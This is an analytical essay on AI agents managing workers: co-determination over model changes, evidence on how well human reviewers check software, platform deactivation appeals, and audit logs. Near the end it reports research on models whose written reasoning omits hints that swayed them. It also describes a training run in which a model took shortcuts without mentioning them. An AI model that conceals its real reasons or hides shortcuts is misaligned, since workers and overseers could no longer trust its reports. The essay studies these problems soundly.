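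The council also wanted its own access to the system to run checks. The company replied that councils hardly use such access where they have it, and Bargmann concedes that many works councillors still lack the technical skills. An outside expert can help with the negotiations, but someone has to keep checking the system afterwards. Telekom's council has staff and a permanent working group for this, which a council of three in a firm with 40 employees does not have.

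Bargmann's account comes from a foundation close to the trade unions and quotes only the council and the union. It was also written before the pilot was evaluated, so it is good evidence of what a strong council can get into a contract, but it does not yet show whether anyone was treated more fairly as a result.

### Replacing the model behind a scheduling agent

An agreement can go out of date when an employer changes the agent's model, even if its wording stays the same. When Andon Labs gave Mona, the agent running its Stockholm café, a different model, a barista noticed that Mona became stricter. The same could happen in a German warehouse with 120 pickers, where an agent writes the rota and 40 people work each Saturday. Over 12 weeks there are 480 Saturday shifts, and the first model gives each picker four.

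The employer then switches to a newer model with the same instructions, including one to avoid last-minute changes. Because 30 pickers hardly ever ask to swap, the new model gives each of them seven Saturdays in the next 12 weeks, while the other 90 get three each. The total is still 480 Saturday shifts, and no single shift breaks a rule. A picker who appealed against one Saturday would probably lose, because she can't see the other 119 rotas. The council can compare them all and would see the pattern.

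It is unclear whether the employer needed the council's consent for the switch, and German courts do not appear to have ruled on a similar one. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* argues that co-determination regularly applies when an employer adds AI components to an existing IT system. By that reasoning, a new model that also predicted who would call in sick would need consent. If the new model did the same job with the same data, the employer could argue that the council had already approved the system and that the switch was only maintenance.

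That argument suits ordinary software better than an agent. The council can see when a program's list of functions grows, but a language model has no such list, and the old model could probably have predicted sick leave too if someone had asked it to. So it makes more sense to look at the agent's data, instructions and powers, and at the rotas it produces. Section 87 separately requires the council's consent to how working hours are distributed over the week. Councils can give that consent in advance by agreeing rules for the rota, and a rota that broke those rules would breach the agreement whichever model wrote it.

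A good agreement would settle the matter beforehand. It could include terms like these:

- An annex records the model and its version, the agent's instructions, the data it receives and the actions it can take. Altering any of these counts as a change.
- Before a change, the employer has the new version write the rotas for the past 12 weeks again and gives the council both sets. The seven-Saturday pattern would then show up before anyone had to work it.
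- Nobody works more than five Saturdays in 12 weeks. If the test stays within limits of this kind, the employer may go ahead after two weeks' notice, and otherwise it needs consent.
- During a dispute the employer returns to the old version. Suppliers withdraw old models, so a supervisor must be able to write the rota by hand if necessary.
- Urgent security fixes can go in at once, provided the council hears about them the same day.

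The limits are meant to prevent delay. If the supplier released an update every month and each one required full negotiations, the talks would never end, and the council would soon be approving updates without reviewing them. Bargmann already sees frequent software releases shortening the useful life of agreements at Telekom. Testing each update against fixed limits would let harmless ones through and leave the council time for the rest. The test would miss any harm that nobody had thought to measure, so the council would still need to listen to complaints.

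The employer could end the agreement with three months' notice, unless the two sides had agreed otherwise. But on matters that the conciliation committee can decide, such as the Saturday limit, the old terms continue to apply until there is a new agreement.

### Spain's right to know without a right to block

Spain gave works councils a weaker right, which companies can comply with more easily. Since 2021, the Workers' Statute has required companies to tell the works council about the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms or AI systems that affect decisions on working conditions or on getting and keeping a job. The "Rider Law", which introduced this duty, also presumes that delivery couriers are employees, but the duty applies to companies in every sector.

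A Spanish council could therefore learn that the warehouse system counted items per hour and ignored scanner faults. It could also give its opinion before the employer introduced or revised a system for controlling work. But the employer may go ahead even if the council objects, and no conciliation committee can impose different terms.

Information can still lead to change through other routes, as it did in the Italian unions' case against Deliveroo. If a Spanish council discovered that a system penalised sick leave, it could go to the labour inspectorate or to court. That takes longer than withholding consent and only works if the fault is illegal, so it would not change a rota that was unpleasant but lawful.

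Austrian law goes further than Spain's for the most intrusive systems. Employers need a works agreement to use monitoring technology that affects human dignity, according to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023).

### Does representation change what happens to workers?

The most relevant evidence comes from call centres, where software timed and recorded people's work long before warehouses used AI. Virginia Doellgast's *Disintegrating Democracy at Work* (2012) compares call centres in the German and American telecommunications industries. German works councils used their rights over monitoring to limit how closely managers tracked individuals, and they pressed for jobs with more discretion. American unions had no comparable legal rights and found this harder, even where many workers were members. German companies also moved work to subcontractors with weaker representation, so some of the protection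 covered fewer people over time.

Case studies of this kind explain well how councils get results, but the two countries also differ in training, dismissal law and much else, which makes it hard to isolate the councils' effect. The same problem applies to the gap the OECD found between American and European firms in using software to sanction workers.

Studies of technology adoption use larger samples and reach mixed results. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) analysed a 2016 survey of German employers and found that workplaces with a works council had less digital technology than comparable workplaces without one. However, councils accepted more of it where many employees did physically demanding work, which suggests that they are selective and more willing to accept machines that reduce physical strain. Belloc, Burdin and Landini studied more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries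 and found that those with employee representatives were *more* likely to use robots and AI tools for data analysis.

None of this evidence supports the claim that representation stops companies from modernising, but it does not prove that representation helps them modernise either. Large, successful firms are more likely to have both representatives and robots, and statistical controls may not remove that difference entirely. The OECD's experiment with consultation in three German firms was better designed to show cause, but it was very small.

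These studies also measure technology and job quality, not how many wrong warnings or dismissals a council prevented. Germany's trade union federation, the DGB, has every reason to cite favourable research, but it acknowledges in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) that reliable studies of how AI affects employees and the quality of their work are rare. The case for works councils therefore rests mainly on their powers, which are unusually strong on paper, and on examples of councils that used them well.

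### Who has no works council

German law provides for a works council wherever a business normally has at least five permanent employees, but staff must organise the election themselves, and in most small firms nobody does. Recent surveys by Germany's Institute for Employment Research have found a council in fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces, although those with a council employ roughly two-fifths of private-sector staff. Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, so even under German law its shop would have been too small for a council.

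Self-employed drivers and couriers cannot elect a works council. Witzak (2026), in *A window of opportunity at risk*, argues that individual rights remain largely ineffective for platform workers because the platform knows far more than they do and they rarely meet one another. Witzak wants Germany to use the Platform Work Directive to give these workers networks independent of the platforms and formal rights to consultation. The Oxford study of Uber drivers' pay supports the claim that platforms know more than their workers. But the drivers in that study pooled their records with the help of a non-profit and data protection law, so workers can act together without a works council.

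Employed couriers can vote for a works council, but they may not be entitled to a separate one for their city. A German food delivery company managed couriers in some cities from local offices. In others, which it called "remote cities", it managed them mainly through an app, while coordinators in the nearest city with an office handled their sick notes, changed their shifts and decided on warnings and dismissals. Couriers in several remote cities elected councils in 2022 and 2023, and the company challenged the elections in court.

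In January 2026 the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) largely sided with the company. *7 ABR 26/24* (2026), one of three related decisions, held that a workplace must have at least minimal management of its own before it can have its own council. The couriers' representatives had argued that digital work called for a different test, based on the workers' shared interests. The court answered that a council needs a counterpart with the authority to negotiate, and left any new definition to parliament. It sent back to a lower court the question of whether the employee who filed the company's challenge to the election was properly authorised to do so.

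The couriers still have some representation. According to Eurofound's *Germany* (2026), they count as part of the nearest office city or the central operation, and the ruling keeps councils at the level where managers can make decisions. This aim is sensible, because a council in a remote city might have had no manager to negotiate with, only an app. But the couriers may hardly know their representatives.

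The same reasoning could affect a retail chain that replaces its branch managers with an AI agent and keeps the remaining human authority at head office. According to Eurofound, the court held that managing couriers through an app is no substitute for local management, so an AI agent running a branch probably wouldn't count as local management either. A branch that had its own council might then lose the right to elect one. Section 3 of the Act lets unions and employers agree on another structure, such as one council for each region, but the chain would have to be willing to sign, or the union would have to be strong enough to make it do so.

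## Do human reviews and appeals correct wrong decisions?

A right to review helps a worker only if the reviewer finds the mistake and reverses it. Experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers will, because people asked to check software's recommendations tend to follow them. The best record of real appeals comes from Australia, where a tribunal has ordered platforms to take back a small number of drivers and couriers since 2025. The tribunal's results may differ from the experiments partly because it hears the worker's side, which the participants don't.

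### What a reviewer needs

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the most influential account of meaningful human control in 2018. The phrase is older, and *Meaningful human control* (2021) traces it to debates about autonomous weapons. The 2018 account adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes as concerning the link between a person and the mechanism that produces a decision.

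They set two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so its behaviour changes when those reasons change. The picker's broken scanner was a good reason not to warn her. A system that would send the same warning whether or not the scanner worked fails this condition.

Tracing means that at least one person who helps design or run the system understands what it can do and can properly answer for what it does. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes the original paper's claim that a system without such a person is not under meaningful human control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive" it may be. An AI manager that always made fair decisions would therefore still fail this requirement if nobody at the company understood or endorsed them.

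*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can respond perfectly to someone's immediate reasons and still fail their more distant ones. For example, a supervisor tells an agent to reduce lateness this month, and it warns everyone who arrives late, including good employees whose train broke down. The agent has followed the instruction, but the company wanted a reliable workforce and may now lose some of its reliable employees.

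The same paper discusses the argument that the reasons must be good ones, not just whatever motivates the person in charge. An agent that finds grounds to dismiss an employee because the manager dislikes him is very responsive to the manager, but it is not under meaningful control in this sense. The leading question that lab staff put to Luna shows how easily an operator can let an agent know which answer would be welcome.

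For someone reviewing a single decision, these conditions suggest much the same requirements as the legal test for human involvement: power to change the outcome, information beyond the software's own summary, and enough time to use it. The reviewer also needs independence, meaning she did not make the original decision and won't suffer for overturning it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) similarly ask for power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

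Independence is the requirement that employers can most easily neglect, because a supervisor can have authority and competence while reviewing her own decision.

### How well people check software

A hiring experiment from the University of Washington gives the clearest recent evidence. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) asked 528 people online to choose candidates for 16 jobs, with recommendations that appeared to come from an AI. The white and non-white applicants were equally qualified, but the researchers made some of the recommendations favour applicants of a particular race.

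Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the recommendations were biased, participants' choices shifted toward whichever group the AI favoured. With severely biased recommendations, they followed the AI up to about 90% of the time.

Those participants had nothing at stake, and the candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. They could have detected the bias only by noticing a pattern across several choices, and a manager approving one warning at a time would have to do the same. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that reviewers miss bias spread over many decisions, but weaker evidence that they would miss a plain factual error in one.

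Recruiters made an AI's shortlists fairer in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which scored shortlists on how evenly they treated women and men, with higher scores meaning fairer lists. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. When recruiters chose from those recommendations, the score rose to 0.791, close to the 0.813 that recruiters achieved by searching for candidates themselves. The fairest lists came from recruiters who searched manually after working through the AI's suggestions. A shortlist can score well on this measure and still leave out the best candidate.

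Better software may also make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs with AI assistance of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse AI, because they put in less effort and followed its recommendations more readily. A company that improves its AI manager could therefore end up with reviewers who catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

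*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But where people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved the result. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has become far more capable since, so people alone probably outperform it on fewer tasks now.

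A reviewer can therefore contribute most when she has information the software lacks. In the picker's case, the easiest way to learn about the broken scanner is to ask the picker.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, thinks the usual legal response, requiring human oversight, is counterproductive. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and finds two faults. The vast majority of the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the protection lawmakers expect. Requiring oversight anyway creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt bad software and harder to hold vendors and policymakers to account.

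The argument also applies to employers. Suppose a retailer installs a system that often mistakes approved leave for absence, and has supervisors sign each warning. Without those signatures, the retailer might never have risked using the system. If an employee complains, the retailer can point to the supervisor's signature. The supervisor takes the blame for an error she had ten seconds to notice, and the retailer has less reason to replace the system.

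Green proposes instead that an agency would have to justify an algorithm before using it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the algorithm. Private employers have no equivalent public process, although a German works council can demand similar evidence before it consents.

One reply is that oversight could work better than it did in the experiments. The participants usually had power over the answer but little independent information, so they lacked one of the things Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. The recruiters who made shortlists fairer also show that oversight can remove some bias, if not all. Abolishing the duty would lose that benefit, and employers who wanted to save money would probably keep the software and drop the reviewers.

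This reply justifies keeping human review, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence. An employer can measure how well its reviewers work by adding cases with known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch. If they caught 20 out of 100, their approval would be a weak safeguard. The test is cheap, and a company that refused to run it would be asking workers to trust reviewers whose accuracy it had never measured.

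### Fairer decisions, or decisions that feel fairer

Explanations and appeals can make people feel better about a process without changing its results. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a loan decision with or without an explanation, human oversight and a chance to contest it. Explanations made participants think they were better informed, and the chance to contest made them see the procedure as fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect.

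That study involved no real loan, so nobody won an appeal. An employer could therefore raise its workers' opinion of a system by adding an appeal button, even if no appeal ever succeeded. Workers would then have a version of the false security Green describes. Still, the participants were right to value the chance to contest a decision more than the mere presence of a human, because only contesting it lets them supply missing facts.

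Explanations don't reliably help reviewers either. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) had people use AI to guess someone's occupation from a short biography, with highlights showing which words had influenced the AI. The highlights changed how often participants overrode the AI, but did not help them tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Participants reacted to whether the highlighted words looked fair, which is a separate question from whether the answer was right.

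An explanation is more likely to change the outcome when it goes to someone who knows what happened. A reviewer can learn very little from "You completed 61 items an hour on Tuesday", but the picker will know which shift to talk about. Researchers do not seem to have tested this properly, for example by giving detailed reasons to randomly chosen workers and comparing how many appeals succeed. The best available evidence comes from tribunal cases in which vague accusations made it hard for drivers to respond.

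### Human managers get it wrong too

Human review can add prejudice to a decision as well as remove it. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large American employers. Their paper, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, reports that applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back than similar applicants with distinctively white names.

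Managers also misjudge people they already know. In *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, Benson, Li and Shue studied nearly 30,000 employees on the management track of a large North American retail chain. Women were rated higher than men on performance but lower on potential, and the lower potential ratings explained a good part of the gap in promotions. The women then did better than their potential ratings had predicted.

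Human discretion can also make accurate software less useful. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) followed 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Employees hired with the test stayed longer. But managers who more often overrode its recommendations hired people who left sooner, so on average their exceptions reflected bias or poor judgement rather than special knowledge.

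*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a newer experiment in which a recruitment company randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a person or with an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more of the applicants were still in the job after a month. Having AI collect information for people may be a better use of both than asking people to approve an AI's conclusions.

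These studies weaken any argument for human review that assumes the reviewer is fair and attentive, but they don't justify removing human review. Most of them concern hiring and promotion, where managers predict how well someone will do, while many disciplinary disputes depend on what happened. A fault in an AI manager can also affect every branch within a day, whereas a prejudiced supervisor harms one team. However, an employer can test software on thousands of cases and correct it, which is much harder to do with a supervisor. Workers need a way to challenge decisions made by either.

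### Ten thousand workers and a detector

Even accurate software can produce mostly wrong accusations when it looks for something rare. Suppose 50 of a hypothetical platform's 10,000 workers commit serious misconduct in a given month, and its detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. A supplier could truthfully advertise this detector as about 99% accurate, but it would flag about 100 workers wrongly and 45 correctly.

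| | Workers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Committed serious misconduct | 50 | 45 |
| Did nothing wrong | 9,950 | about 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 145 |

About 69% of the flagged workers are innocent. The detector flags only a small share of innocent workers, but there are so many of them that it still flags more innocent workers than guilty ones. If misconduct were ten times as common, the detector would correctly flag 450 people and wrongly flag 95, so only 17% of the flagged workers would be innocent. A platform therefore needs to know how common misconduct is before it can tell how likely a flagged worker is to be guilty.

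Reviewing all 145 cases at 30 minutes each takes about 72 hours, or nearly two weeks' work for one full-time employee. A company with 10,000 workers can afford that. The platform could save most of that time by suspending everyone flagged and reviewing only those who appeal. If a fifth of both the innocent and the guilty workers appeal, the reviews take under 15 hours, but about 80 of the roughly 100 innocent workers never get one.

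A fifth may be optimistic, since many of the deactivated workers in the Texas survey could not work out how to appeal. In a larger comparison, from American health insurance, patients in private Medicare plans appealed fewer than 12% of refusals to approve treatment in 2023, according to the research organisation KFF. Insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that patients did appeal. People with strong cases may be likelier to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 80% of all refusals were wrong, but some of the patients who didn't appeal very likely had good cases too.

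The benefit of reviewing every flag also depends on the reviewer. One who judges nine out of ten cases correctly would clear about 90 of the 100 innocent workers, but also four or five of the 45 guilty ones, which matters a great deal if the alleged misconduct is assault. A reviewer who followed the software 90% of the time, whatever the evidence, would spend the same 72 hours but clear only about ten of the innocent workers, along with four or five of the guilty ones.

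The calculation also gives a rough way to spot the second reviewer. A good reviewer should reject roughly two thirds of this detector's flags. If the platform's staff approve nearly all of them, either the detector is much better than its makers claim or the staff aren't really reviewing the flags.

### Appeals in Seattle and Washington State

Seattle, Washington State and Australia have given app workers a formal way to contest losing their accounts. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* and the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections* explain the two American schemes. The Australian figures come mainly from the draft report of an independent review, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Closing Loopholes* (2026).

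| | Seattle | Washington State | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal | App workers who did at least 25% of their recent work in the city, or whose alleged incident happened there | Ride-hailing drivers locked out for three or more consecutive days, with exceptions | Platform workers with six months of regular work who earn less than A$183,100 a year |
| Who decides | The company, then a court if the worker sues | A process that each company agrees with the drivers' centre | The Fair Work Commission, a national tribunal |
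| How many appealed | Unknown | Unknown | 380 by the end of 2025 |
| How many won | Unknown | Unknown | Eight orders to restore access by 22 April 2026, not counting settlements |
| How long it took | Unknown; workers may sue 14 days after challenging the decision | Unknown | 167 days without access in one case; no published average |

Seattle's ordinance took effect on 1 January 2025. In most cases the company must notify the worker before blocking her account and let her see the records behind the decision. She has 90 days from the notice to challenge the decision through the company's procedure. She can sue once the company gives its initial response or 14 days after she submits the challenge, whichever comes first. Advance notice may let a worker who acts quickly contest the decision while she is still earning.

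Until June 2027, the Seattle Office of Labor Standards can check only whether a company followed the required steps, such as sending the notice and records, not whether it had a permissible reason to deactivate a worker. A wrongly deactivated worker can still take the company to court. After that date, according to the office's leaflet *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?*, the company will have to show that a violation of its policy more likely than not occurred and that the penalty was proportionate.

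In March 2026, a federal appeals court rejected an attempt by Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart to block the ordinance. Companies have had to send the city summary data every quarter since July 2025. The city may already hold some of the best evidence on whether company reviews correct mistakes, but it does not appear to have published how many workers appeal or how many succeed.

Washington State hired the Drivers Union to run a centre that represents drivers in their appeals. The first contract was worth $5.4 million over two years, in a state with an estimated 85,000 drivers, according to Insurance Journal's *Washington Selects Operator for Rideshare Driver Resource Center* (2022). That is about $32 per driver per year, and the contract also covered other services. The state requires each company to agree an appeals process with the centre and to tell drivers who lose their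 accounts that they may have a right to appeal.

The union had already run a similar centre in Seattle. In its *2021 Annual Narrative Report*, it wrote that "rights alone have little impact without a support system". The union provides that support, so it had an interest in saying this, but the low rates of appeal elsewhere suggest that it is right.

The exceptions weaken the scheme considerably. GeekWire's *Uber inks first in the nation deal with Washington state* reports that Uber's agreement with the state, which covered about 35,000 drivers, did not let a driver appeal over alleged assault, harassment, discrimination, fraud or driving under the influence. Caution is reasonable in such cases, but these accusations also do the most damage to an innocent driver, and the Amsterdam cases showed how poorly documented a company's fraud reviews can be.

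### Appeals in Australia

Australia's scheme comes closest to meeting the conditions for a real review. The Fair Work Commission is independent of the platforms and can order them to restore a worker's access and pay lost income. A worker must normally apply within 21 days. The government's code, in force since February 2025, also requires platforms to give the worker a preliminary notice with enough information to respond.

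The tribunal had dismissed 63 of the 380 applications made by the end of 2025, mostly because the worker or the case fell outside the scheme. By late April 2026 it had ordered platforms to reactivate workers and pay lost income in eight cases. Dividing eight by 380 doesn't give a success rate, because some of the other cases were still open and workers may have settled or got their accounts back before a decision.

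Ordinary unfair dismissal claims follow a similar pattern. Australian employees lodged 4,841 in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025*. That quarter, the Commission closed 4,030 claims without a decision, found 33 dismissals unfair and found 17 fair. Most employees who gained anything must have done so through a settlement, and the statistics don't show whether those settlements corrected a mistake or just ended a dispute. When the Commission decided a case, it took 110.5 days on average.

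Platform workers can wait longer. Uber Eats cut off one courier on 29 July 2025. He applied to the Fair Work Commission three days later and won on 12 January 2026, after 167 days without access. An order for lost pay can make up for much of that, but workers still have to pay rent while they wait.

Applying to a tribunal is sometimes enough to make a company reconsider. Uber deactivated another driver on 8 April 2025 and restored his account on 19 May, just before it had to file its response with the Fair Work Commission. It then argued that the tribunal should dismiss his claim because there was nothing left to remedy. The tribunal disagreed and ordered Uber to pay him for the weeks he had lost. The Transport Workers' Union's *Fair Work Commission orders lost pay in landmark victory* (2025) reports the tribunal's reasoning that Uber could otherwise reactivate workers at any point and "deny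 meaningful redress". According to the union, the driver had been assaulted by passengers whom he had asked to stop taking drugs in his car.

The cases also offer evidence about the companies' own reviews. An Amazon Flex driver accused of a serious violation during a delivery replied that the house was open and that he had mistaken a man working on a side door for the customer. He gave Amazon the phone numbers of two people who could support him. Amazon deactivated him less than 24 hours after its warning, and the tribunal later ordered it to take him back and pay his lost earnings. Amazon says a human is always involved. If so, that person had the power to clear him and information that might have justified doing so, but seems to have made little use of either.

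In one case, Uber said it had reviewed an earlier complaint against a driver but gave the tribunal no evidence of what the review involved. The commissioner criticised Uber's notices to the driver as vague. One accused him of "multiple instances of discrimination", which is hard to answer without knowing who complained or when. Neither company could rely on its procedure in these cases, though the procedures may work better in the many cases that never reach a tribunal.

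### When winning doesn't prove innocence

Four of the eight workers who won reactivation had been accused of serious misconduct, three of them of sexual harassment or assault. The tribunal found that Uber or Uber Eats had too little evidence, not that the accusers had lied. Australian tribunals expect stronger evidence for serious allegations before accepting that they are probably true, and they give little weight to a written complaint if nobody can question the person who made it.

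This protects drivers from false accusations but has some disadvantages for passengers. A passenger who uses an app to report an assault may not want to face questions about it from the driver's representative. WESNET, a network of women's services, told the Closing Loopholes review that requiring victims to testify could retraumatise them. Uber objected that giving a driver the details of a complaint could reveal who made it. The courier who waited 167 days won a case in which Uber had withheld such details.

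It can be hard to tell whether an appeal corrected a mistake. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) describes a speeding case in which three passengers complained about one driver within four months, and Uber's records put him at 89 km/h in a 40 km/h zone on one trip. He denied the allegations and pointed to a clean record over 6,000 trips. A commissioner ordered Uber to reinstate him. The passengers had not testified, and Uber had not supplied enough raw data to support its speed readings.

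The commissioner thought it unlikely that the driver had driven dangerously, partly because of his record. That seems generous, given three separate complaints, but it was Uber's job to produce the data and it had every opportunity to do so. Uber has appealed. A count of successful appeals would include this case whether the tribunal corrected an injustice or put a dangerous driver back on the road.

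The Transport Workers' Union represented the drivers in both the speeding case and the lost-pay case. Workers without a representative may turn to AI, which can make a case easier to start but not necessarily easier to win. In November 2026 the Federal Court dismissed an Uber driver's challenge to a deactivation after finding that his AI-assisted arguments revealed no error it could correct, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver's challenge to deactivation* (2026). Since July the tribunal has had the power to dismiss deactivation claims that are frivolous or hopeless.

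Uber wants the legal test to be whether the platform had reasonable grounds to believe the misconduct happened, not whether it did happen. The draft review found merit in this. It would spare passengers from testifying and let platforms act on a consistent pattern of complaints. But a driver could then prove to the tribunal that an incident never happened and still lose because Uber's mistake was reasonable. The tribunal would be reviewing how carefully the platform made its decision, and would no longer always correct a wrong one.

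A less drastic change would be to let the tribunal award platform workers compensation without reinstating them. It can currently order a platform to pay lost income only if it also orders the platform to take the worker back. When it finds that an ordinary employee was unfairly dismissed, it usually awards money instead of reinstatement. In the last quarter of 2025, it ordered compensation 24 times and reinstatement six times. With this change, the tribunal could compensate a driver whom Uber had treated unfairly without reinstating him when the evidence left a serious doubt about safety.

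## How would these rights have to work for an agent that decides all day?

A tribunal reviewing a deactivation has a date, a notice and an accusation to examine. But an AI agent running a shop makes dozens of smaller choices a day about shifts, tasks and ratings, which together can cost a worker much of her income without giving her anything to appeal. Existing rights could still help her, but only if lawmakers changed what counts as a decision, what the agent's records contain and who checks them.

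### Hours that shrink without a decision

Suppose a shop assistant without guaranteed hours usually works 30 hours a week. She turns down two late shifts, and the agent that writes the rota starts giving her slightly less work.

| Week | Hours | Total for the last four weeks | Fall from her usual 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 118 | 2% |
| 2 | 26 | 114 | 5% |
| 3 | 24 | 108 | 10% |
| 4 | 22 | 100 | 17% |
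| 5 | 20 | 92 | 23% |
| 6 | 18 | 84 | 30% |

By week six she works 40% less than before, although no week was more than two hours shorter than the last. The rights to explanation and review fail here because they apply to individual decisions. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, she would have to identify a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and losing two hours on a rota hardly qualifies. The Platform Work Directive comes closer to covering her case. Its preamble treats limits on access to assignments as a restriction, which only a person may impose, but it doesn't specify how large the limit must be.

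The law could settle that with a numerical trigger, such as treating a 20% fall in hours over four weeks as a restriction. The assistant would reach that point in week five, when her four-week total drops below 96 hours. A person would then have to decide whether to keep the cut, and give her written reasons. She could contest the cut as she would a suspension.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers about the AI systems they used, including two crew members at chains that schedule staff by software. It concludes that workers directed by AI need ways to inspect, contest and discuss its patterns over time. Only five of the 16 worked under such systems, so the interviews show that the need exists but not how common it is.

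The trigger would need a sensible baseline. If the law compared each four-week period with the one before, an agent could cut hours by 5% every time without setting off the trigger, and the assistant would lose almost half her hours in a year. If the law instead compared each period with her average over the previous year, the same cuts would set off the trigger in the sixth period. She would have lost about a quarter of her hours by then, which is still a large loss before anyone has to explain it.

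Hours also vary by chance. If a worker's weekly hours have a standard deviation of six hours, and each week is independent of the last, chance alone will produce a 20% fall in about 2% of four-week periods. At a 20% threshold, a branch with 40 such workers would get around 12 false alarms a year, which one manager could easily handle. A 10% threshold would produce about 80.

Everyone's hours might fall by a quarter after Christmas, which would set off the trigger. The trigger would not forbid the cut, and a single explanation could cover the whole branch. Comparing each worker only with her colleagues would avoid setting it off in such cases, but it would miss an employer that hired too many people and spread the work thinly, as Uber drivers suspect Uber of doing. For couriers, who choose when to log in, the trigger would have to count offers or earnings per hour online.

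### The reasons an agent gives

The assistant can now ask why her hours fell, and the agent might answer that weekday sales were down. But a language model can write a fluent explanation even if it is false. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reveals what actually influenced the model's decision.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download on multiple-choice questions that came with hints. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged it. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. The average was 53.9% for hints suggesting that somebody favoured a particular answer. Andon Labs' leading question to its agent Luna was this kind of hint.

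Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they answer. In a keyword count, they mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases in their reasoning but in only 28.6% of their answers, and an employee would normally see only the answers. These figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test also used exam questions, which are very different from shop rotas. Still, it gives no reason to accept an agent's account of itself without checking it.

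Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of shortcut-related terms fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant. The affected run was small and not part of any product, but a developer who penalised an agent for writing that it had cut a woman's hours because she was pregnant might get an agent that still cut her hours and no longer wrote down why.

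A log of what the agent received and did is therefore more important to the assistant than the agent's explanation. The software around an agent can record the files it opened, the messages it received and the actions it took, without relying on the agent's own account. If the agent claims to have considered her sick note but the log shows that it never opened the file, a reviewer can reject the claim.

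*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging inputs, actions, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. It also recommends that developers let end users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. But at work the end user is usually the employer, so the assistant would need a separate right to see the log.

The log must also be detailed enough to be useful. A draft internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force lists seven minimum fields for agents' audit records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that these fields include the requested action but leave out details such as its recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that an agent had sent a warning, but not to whom.

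Even a good log shows only that the agent had the sales figures and the assistant's two refusals, not which led it to cut her hours. *Position* (2026), a paper on consistency in language models, describes a test that changes the factor given as decisive in the model's explanation and checks whether the model's answer changes. The employer could run the rota again with normal weekday sales. If the agent still cut the assistant's hours, poor sales were probably not the reason. The employer could then restore the original sales figures, remove her refusals and run the rota again.

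In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) want people to have this kind of "what-if" access. They argue that common technical explanations can show at most that a model makes mistakes in similar cases, which is not enough to overturn a decision. Better grounds for overturning it are that the system had wrong information, that it ignored information that would have changed the outcome, or that equally good models disagree about the case.

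Disagreement between models gives a minimum chance of error. Suppose 20 equally good models assess a case using accurate data, and 14 recommend a warning while six do not. Whichever answer is correct, at least six of the models are wrong. Unless the employer has a good reason to trust its own model more than the others, its decision has at least about a 30% chance of being wrong. Running the same agent 20 times would be easier, but every run would share the agent's faults, so agreement among them would be much weaker evidence that the decision is right.

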